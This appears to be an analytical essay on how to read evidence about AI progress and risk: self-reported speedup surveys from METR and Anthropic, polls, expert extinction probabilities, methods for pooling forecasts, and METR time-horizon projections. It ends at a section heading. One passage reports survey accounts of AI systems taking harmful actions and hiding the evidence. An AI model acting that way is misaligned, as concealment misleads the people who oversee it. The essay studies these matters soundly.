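METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Researchers can't correct later surveys by subtracting 40 points from every answer, because that gap comes from 16 people using tools that developers have since replaced. METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and measure.

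### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed from AI. The medians for the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times depending on which of three wordings METR used. Two of those wordings did not produce roughly equivalent answers, although METR had designed them to do so.

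When AI changes which tasks people do, they can get much faster at a task without producing much more value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a day. The gain in value is small if the project hardly needed a dashboard and the researcher would never have built one by hand.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff, who responded at a much higher rate, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious. METR weakly favours the view that they were more accurate. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

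### Staff surveys in risk reports

Self-reports of productivity matter in arguments about AI risk because of the worry that AI will speed up AI research until safety work and governments can't keep up. Anthropic watches for two signs of this: a model that could replace its researchers, and a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. It has used staff surveys to judge both.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was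 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%, so even a unanimous result would leave a very wide range of possible estimates. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may well be right, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any misunderstanding among the others was less likely to be found. In the survey, Anthropic also told employees that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" a risk level,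 and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was probably correct, even though the survey gave it little support.

Anthropic used two further surveys in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on tests of the model. In one, with 18 participants, one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. That one person is about 6% of the participants, but this does not mean there is a 6% chance that the model could do the job. Anthropic did not discuss the question with staff this time, but suspected that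 doing so would lower the numbers, as it had for the previous model.

In the other survey, technical staff estimated their uplift compared with having no AI, and the typical answer was about 4 times. The Decoder reports that 130 employees took part in March 2026 and that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. It is also unclear what the employees were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work for every hour they do now. An employee who was only recalling how quickly they had finished a few coding tasks would mean something much weaker by "4 times".

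Anthropic did not treat a fourfold uplift as fourfold progress. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Reaching 2, it added, would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40. Suppose that progress grows as a fixed power of uplift:

progress multiplier = uplift^e

Then 40^e = 2 gives e ≈ 0.19, and an uplift of 4 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If staff exaggerated and the true uplift is only 2, the factor falls to about 1.14. But if e is 0.5, an uplift of 4 doubles the pace. The conclusion depends far more on e than on the survey, and no respondent reported e, which is Anthropic's estimate of how progress responds to researchers' output.

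Citing the survey to show that AI research now moves four times as fast treats workers' impressions as a measurement of a whole field. Citing "below 2" as a measured speed would be a similar mistake that errs toward reassurance, because Anthropic computed that figure from the survey and its own estimate of e.

By September 2026, METR suspected that the fourfold self-reports had been too high, as it says in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the same document, Anthropic judges the pace of research by an index of test scores and by internal measures of acceleration. It finds no sustained doubling of that pace due to AI, but is less confident than in earlier reports that this risk is low. The staff surveys had serious flaws, but outsiders could examine some of the surveys, whereas many of the internal measures are confidential.

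### Opinion polls

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This figure is a share of people and does not directly measure the probability of extinction. If every American put the chance at 1% and found that alarming, the poll would show 100% concern. Likewise, the remaining 27% is not evidence that AI is safe.

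A poll of any size shows only what people think about AI. This applies even to the 2025 Ipsos survey described by Stanford HAI, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Even to learn what probability people have in mind, a pollster has to ask for one, as surveys of experts do.

### When to ask people

A poll is direct evidence of whether voters are worried, and a survey is direct evidence of respondents' reasons and intentions. In the AI Index and McKinsey survey, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using AI agents at full scale. That is good evidence of what holds these organisations back, whether or not their fears are justified.

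People can also report experiences that nobody else records. METR's survey of technical workers collected accounts of AI systems taking harmful actions and trying to hide the evidence. Investigators would need to check each account before counting it as an incident, but they can only check cases that someone has reported.

Self-reports can expose a fault in an experiment. METR's second trial assigned tasks at random and timed them, but its records did not include the tasks developers had never submitted. METR learned about those tasks by asking the developers, who knew which ones they had held back and why, even though their estimates of their own speed were still unreliable.

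## Probabilities given by experts, and how they are pooled

The example paragraph treats one forecast, a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, as a minimum for "the true risk". Other experts have given figures from under 1% to 70%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because the experts answered different questions.

Three figures from people who have worked at leading AI companies, collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), differ in the period they cover and in whether they are conditional. An Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Williams's figure is a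 conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Someone who thought regulation 90% likely, and certain to work, could accept the 70% and put the overall risk at 7%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 738 researchers took part in 2022 (17% of those contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). In 2023 each participant received one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so no single extinction figure represents all 2,778 participants.

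| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause this outcome, no period stated | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it, no period stated | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The difference is smaller than it looks, because many people answer in round numbers. If the share of people answering at least 10% rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. Chance alone could produce a four-point gap between groups of this size.

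The choice of average makes a bigger difference. The answers to the first question had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. A writer who reports the mean instead of the median therefore more than triples the probability attributed to AI researchers.

In another question, participants assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five outcomes. "Extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This mean is well below 16.2%, even though AI that powerful should, if anything, make extinction more likely. Offering five outcomes probably led people to give less to the worst one.

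Grace and colleagues found larger effects of wording elsewhere. Participants who named the year by which such machines would have a 50% chance of being feasible gave answers that implied a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. In a separate study of college graduates, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing example odds of other rare events.

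With response rates this low, people who worry about AI might have been keener to take part. AI Impacts explains in its methods *FAQ* that it tried to prevent this by obscuring the topic in its invitations and paying participants. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so committed activists probably don't explain the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a different complaint from Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part. He objected that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do, or when. Respondents therefore had to define much of the target quantity themselves.

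The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk, the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of the first question was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, and answered more than two years after the AI researchers did.

In a survey by Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, 3% of AI researchers said existential risk was their biggest worry about AI. The programme's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The 3% is a share of respondents, like the share of worried Americans in the Quinnipiac poll, and not a probability of extinction. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation.

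AI Impacts also ran a 2024 survey. In July 2025, Grace wrote that the results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. The Harvard study, from March 2026, still used the 2023 survey for comparison.

### A tournament and a standing panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants spent months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. They included superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on mostly geopolitical questions, and AI experts. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

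Grace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. These intervals indicate how much each median might change with a different sample of similar people. Reading them as ranges for the risk itself would mistake sampling error in people's opinions for uncertainty about the risk.

In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Participants also estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, which was four times the experts' median for extinction caused by AI and almost six times the superforecasters'.

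The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked them about the same kind of catastrophe under two scenarios. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. If progress by 2030 is rapid, they rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Quoting the 10% as the experts' forecast for this century omits the condition that progress by 2030 is rapid.

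Superforecasters are sometimes more pessimistic than experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the public's figure was 35%.

The institute has had to correct a category error of its own. It asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually judge that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. A report then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. After critics objected in November 2025, the institute restored the original wording.

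### The MIT study's definition of catastrophe

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

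The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. If organisations and governments continued as now, the experts on average put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the average was still above 5% for all 24.

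The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold for deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though much of that total would not involve AI. An expert who added up losses over the period could predict a "catastrophe" without expecting any deaths.

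The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and that volunteers for such a study may be more concerned than other experts. They also say that their averages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. However, MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as if this were a measured property of the risks.

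The chance of at least one catastrophe among the 18 risks depends on how often they would occur together. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But a single crisis could involve cyberattacks, disinformation and dangerous capabilities. If the catastrophes only happened together, the chance of at least one would be no higher than 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

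These figures can share a table only if their definitions come with them:

| Who answered | Event | Period and condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | no period | median 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | extinction | by 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | extinction | by 2100 | median 0.38% |
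| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | more than 10% of people die within five years | by 2100, slow AI progress | median 2% |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | more than 10% of people die within five years | by 2100, rapid AI progress | median 10% |
| Experts on dangerous capabilities (Saeri and colleagues) | over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | late 2025 to late 2030, no new mitigations | mean 21.5% |

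The middle columns are needed because the 3% from 2022 is for extinction, while the 21.5% from 2025 is for a million deaths, which is about 1/800 of 10% of humanity and 1/8,000 of all of it. Without those columns, someone could claim that experts' fears had risen from 3% to 21.5%. Even careful work can attribute an estimate to the wrong group. Saeri and colleagues write that "forecasters" in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters'.

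### Are these numbers only guesses?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on experts' estimates of this risk. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid wiping out humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using well-understood physics. Human extinction from AI has neither a suitable reference class nor a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a probability given without either is just a guess, and that governments owe people a better justification for restricting their freedom.

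Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks can be trusted. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer risk. They calculate that reliably telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another common method. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

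That conclusion is too strong, because their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. Let ε be the lowest probability that the exaggerating forecaster will give. The better forecaster's average advantage in logarithmic score is then about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of that advantage is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the better forecaster needs about

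1.645² × 4/ε²

questions, or roughly 108,000 when ε is 0.01. If the questions are only about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. That is still a lot, but a large forecasting site could collect them.

This doesn't validate forecasts of extinction, because the 1,100 questions would be about things like bank failures and coups, and skill at judging those may not carry over to AI. The lack of a reference class therefore remains the stronger objection, and it applies to a low figure like 0.38% as much as to 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that even the superforecasters' figures may be far off, but they mention only overestimation. They leave aside possible underestimation because, they argue, people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

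Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. Some of what they describe is correct averaging rather than exaggeration. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%, the average of the two.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast. Hickman argues that stating a probability makes such claims clearer, lets others follow how a view changes, and shows over time whose judgement to trust. For example, before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, officials and newspapers gave conflicting predictions, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December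 to 70% two weeks before the invasion.

Stating probabilities as numbers makes inconsistencies easier to catch, as one of Hickman's examples shows, though she did not intend it to. She imagines a sceptic who gives extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance and a major AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, then raises the chance of extinction to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already gives one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original total. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had said "negligible" and then "still unlikely".

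The accountability that Hickman wants works best for forecasts that can soon be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, but their accuracy on the tests is only slight evidence for that estimate. AI Impacts' respondents did worse on mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to produce publishable theorems 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, and so no earlier than 2043. AI had reached that point by October 2026, when OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts. This error is a reason to distrust these researchers' timelines, but it doesn't show whether their 5% for extinction is too high or too low.

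The two sides disagree less than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests. Both writers support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and Narayanan co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper on its expert panel. Their objection is valid against anyone who presents 5% as a measured risk. But it doesn't show that officials should ignore what experts expect, because officials who do so still have to act on somebody's judgement.

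### Pooling 15% and 20%

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether combining forecasts makes them more accurate if the forecasters share the same biases. The answer depends on the method used for pooling, which is the combining of several people's probabilities for the same event into one. In Lohn's example, two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%.

The simplest method is to average the probabilities:

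p = (p₁ + p₂)/2 = (0.15 + 0.20)/2 = 17.5%

This is the right answer if one of the experts is correct and we have no idea which.

Another method works with odds, o = p/(1 − p). The experts' odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, and 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as taking the square root of their product:

o = √(o₁ × o₂) = √(0.176 × 0.25) ≈ 0.21

This converts to a probability of about 17.4%. The method suits experts who have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. If they agree on how strongly a new fact counts, the method also gives the same result whether they learn it before or after pooling, whereas simple averaging generally does not.

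The two methods barely differ for 15% and 20%, but they can differ greatly when experts are far apart. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Lohn gives the groups' probabilities of existential catastrophe as 0.1% and 25%. Their average is about 12.6%, but averaging the log-odds gives 1.8%. A writer could choose whichever method suits their argument without changing the experts' answers.

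A third method treats the two experts as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose both started from the same prior, the probability they held before seeing any evidence, and then each learned something independent of what the other learned. With prior odds o₀, the pooled odds are

o = o₁ × o₂/o₀

An even prior of 50% makes o₀ equal to 1. The pooled odds are then 0.176 × 0.25, or 0.044, and the probability is 4.2%. This is lower than either expert's figure because each of them started at 50% and found evidence against catastrophe. Other priors give very different results:

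| Prior shared by both experts | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 4.2% |

A lower prior gives a higher result because an expert who started at 1% and now says 15% must have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and two such experts with independent evidence make a much stronger case. The low result of 4.2% therefore depends on a high prior, namely that catastrophe was as likely as not before anyone looked at the evidence. The experts' figures of 15% and 20% are not enough to determine which row applies.

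### Belief and plausibility

Lohn also pools experts without reducing each one to a single probability. For two independent experts, Lohn multiplies their values for certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), and adds up the products that agree:

C = C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂

N = N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂

I = I₁I₂

The remainder is the conflict between them, K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂. Yager's rule adds this conflict to the ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is C and its plausibility is 1 − N.

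The result depends on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%. If they meant ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, and its plausibility is 1 because neither expert gave evidence against it. If they meant belief in safety, the combined belief in catastrophe is only 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. The combined belief in safety (N) is then 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the plausibility of catastrophe is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

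The value 0.32 is the belief in one case and the plausibility in the other. Both come from 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, and only the meaning of the remainder differs. Readers could not interpret a report that gave "0.32" without saying which it was.

Dempster's rule, an older method, discards the conflict and divides the other values by 1 − K. If the experts assign nothing to ignorance, this gives 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, the same result as treating their probabilities as independent evidence and starting from an even prior. The rule has no explicit prior, but in this case its result matches only an even one.

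An analyst may also decide that the experts are only partly reliable. Lohn tries 30% reliability, which changes the experts' estimates to C = 0.045, N = 0.255 and C = 0.06, N = 0.24, with 0.7 assigned to ignorance in each. Both rules then give a belief of about 0.08 and a plausibility of just under 0.6. The rules nearly agree mostly because the analyst has replaced 70% of each expert's estimate with ignorance.

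Lohn's formula for turning these values back into a probability, p = C/(C + N), is questionable. For an expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and otherwise ignorant (C = 0.15, N = 0, I = 0.85), it gives 0.15/0.15, or 100%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance amounts to an even prior, but splitting the ignorance equally would give 0.15 + 0.85/2, or 57.5%.

For the die with three hidden sides, C/(C + N) gives the earlier answer of 1/3, and splitting the ignorance equally gives the 42%. The formula assumes that whatever is hidden follows the visible pattern. This is reasonable when someone has seen both stars and blanks, but it breaks down when all the evidence supports the same answer. For the nearly ignorant expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, the formula gives 25% and an equal split gives about 50%. Neither figure comes from knowledge about AI, so it is better to report C, N and I.

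### How independent are the experts?

Most experts on AI risk are neither fully independent nor identical. They read many of the same papers, use the same models and often know one another. A simple way to allow for this is to add an exponent w to the formula for independent evidence:

o = o₀ × (o₁/o₀ × o₂/o₀)^w

When w is 1, the experts' evidence is independent. When w is 1/2, the prior drops out and the formula averages the log-odds, as if both experts had seen the same evidence. When w is 0.75, the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% combine to about 9% with an even prior and 49% with a prior of 1%. No survey in this section measured w, so the analyst has to choose it.

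The choice matters more in larger groups. Suppose ten experts each start at 1% and move to 5%. The pooled probability is 5% if they all relied on the same evidence, but above 99.99% if each had independent evidence. The second result is not credible for AI extinction, which suggests that experts' opinions rest largely on the same evidence. The answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to AI Impacts' first question likewise amount to far fewer than 1,321 separate pieces of evidence.

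Some methods of questioning experts deliberately make their answers less independent. A Delphi study shows participants each other's answers, which helps clear up misunderstandings but makes later agreement weaker confirmation. The 2022 tournament rewarded people partly for predicting one another's forecasts, because the outcomes would not be known until 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians may now anchor later forecasts. If a new panel also arrives at about 3%, it may be because its members remembered the old figure, rather than because they reached it independently.

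Experts' probabilities also overlap with the other kinds of evidence in the example paragraph. People who forecast AI catastrophes for a living have usually already allowed for recent incidents and the doubling of time horizons in their answers. The paragraph cites those trends alongside the experts' 2% and concludes that the true risk must be "well above 2%". This double counts the trends, unless the writer can show that the experts didn't know about them or gave them too little weight.

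## Projections computed from measured trends

The example paragraph extends METR's trend by one year to predict sevenfold growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Some forecasters extend the same trend much further to predict when AI will be able to automate its own development, which requires several additional assumptions.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A task's length, t, is usually the geometric mean of the successful times of the professionals whom METR pays to attempt it. METR runs each AI model six times on every task, and the success curve it fits to the results is logistic:

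p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is 1/2 when t equals h, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve, so the two horizons are not independent findings. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1. One of the researchers who developed the measure at METR points out that better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because they flatten the curve.

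On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every task of that length.

METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To get the interval, METR repeatedly drew tasks at random from its set and refitted the curve each time. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, largely because the set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The later estimate of 320 minutes comes from the revised task set.

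Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by sight. A METR researcher estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even in software, METR compares models with people new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires, who take longer than experienced staff.

### A test that models are outgrowing

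Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says the test can hardly distinguish between models at this level.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

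In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a revised set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The new tasks extend the range of the measurements, but some measure a different kind of ability. A chart that joins the old and new results in one line should include a note explaining this difference.

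### Errors in the measurements

METR's intervals treat the human completion times as exact. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, from people it recruited mainly through its staff's contacts and paid by the hour. He expects the uncertainty in these times to be enormous and argues that the graph supports no meaningful conclusions.

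*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this objection by including the uncertainty in the human times. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

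The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If every human time is too long by a factor of k, every horizon is too long by that factor, and a projected date moves by log₂ k doubling times. For a factor of 2.3, that is 1.2 doubling times, or about five months if horizons double every 131 days. A tenfold error would move the date by about 14 months.

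Witkin's better argument against the doubling time is that the error may grow with task length. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers on problems from METR's code. If expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, horizons have grown more slowly than the graph shows. For example, if an expert's time is proportional to t^0.8, a doubling time of 131 days becomes 131/0.8, or about 164. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the opposite error, in which stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, making those tasks look too short and growth too slow.

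The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the growth projected over a year from a factor of 10 to a factor of 17. The example paragraph's factor of 7 comes from the longer period since 2023.

A tenfold increase in time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

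### From a trend to a date

A forecaster who wants a date for automated AI development needs at least four things besides METR's measurements.

| What the forecast needs | What people have observed | What forecasters must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The shape of the curve | past horizons, which fit a constant doubling time well | whether doublings will speed up, slow down or stop |
| A threshold | nothing, because no AI has reached the milestone yet | what time horizon would be long enough |
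| A link to real work | some results from inside companies | how far success in tests carries over |
| AI's help with its own development | surveys and estimates of recent progress | how much future systems will speed up research |

Forecasters can choose very different thresholds. For one forecast in 2025, Nikola Jurkovic chose an 80% horizon of 1.5 months and Eli Lifland chose 10 years, partly to allow for the limits of METR's tests. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the trend reaches Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's, even if the two agree about everything else.

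There is now some evidence of how test results relate to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's tests are far too optimistic. Naam compares 80% horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

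However, METR never measured the 26.7 hours. Naam computed it from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, so the 133-fold gap compares a company's data with a projection. When Naam matched the models, the gap at OpenAI shrank to a factor of 33, which is still large. Other evidence also suggests a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, although two of them had the top scores on the index.

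The required success rate also makes a big difference. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If these are the agents for which Naam gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, their 50% horizon is around two hours, ten times as long. Success also varied by task, from 79% on checks of training runs to about 25% on complex coding for inference (running trained models). Human direction matters as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that, under human direction, the company's systems can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

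### Two curves through the same points

In an invented example, the best AI system's time horizon is 15 minutes at first, about 1 hour after one year and 4 hours after two. One curve through these points doubles every 6 months. On another, the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, which gives 15 minutes, 52 minutes and 4 hours. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could choose between the curves from these measurements.

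The second curve has the formula

H = H₀ × 2^n, where n = ln(1 − αt/T₀)/ln(1 − α)

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction in each later one, here 0.1. The horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/α, which is 70 months after the start and just under four years after the last measurement. The curves reach three possible thresholds at very different times:

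| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.7 years after the last measurement | 1.7 years |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 6.1 years | 2.8 years |

A statistical interval around the doubling time covers measurement error, such as variation from which tasks METR happened to include, but it assumes that the chosen curve is right. In this example, a 10% error in the constant doubling time moves the date for one year of work by about 5 months in either direction, while switching curves moves it by 26 months. The 26-month shift is model error, which an interval computed from one curve leaves out.

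More measurements would narrow the interval and might eventually distinguish these two curves. But they could not guarantee that either curve will hold, because companies might run short of money or computing power, or somebody might find a much better training method. A forecaster can allow for such possibilities by assigning probabilities to several curves, but those probabilities are expert judgements.

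### The AI 2027 model

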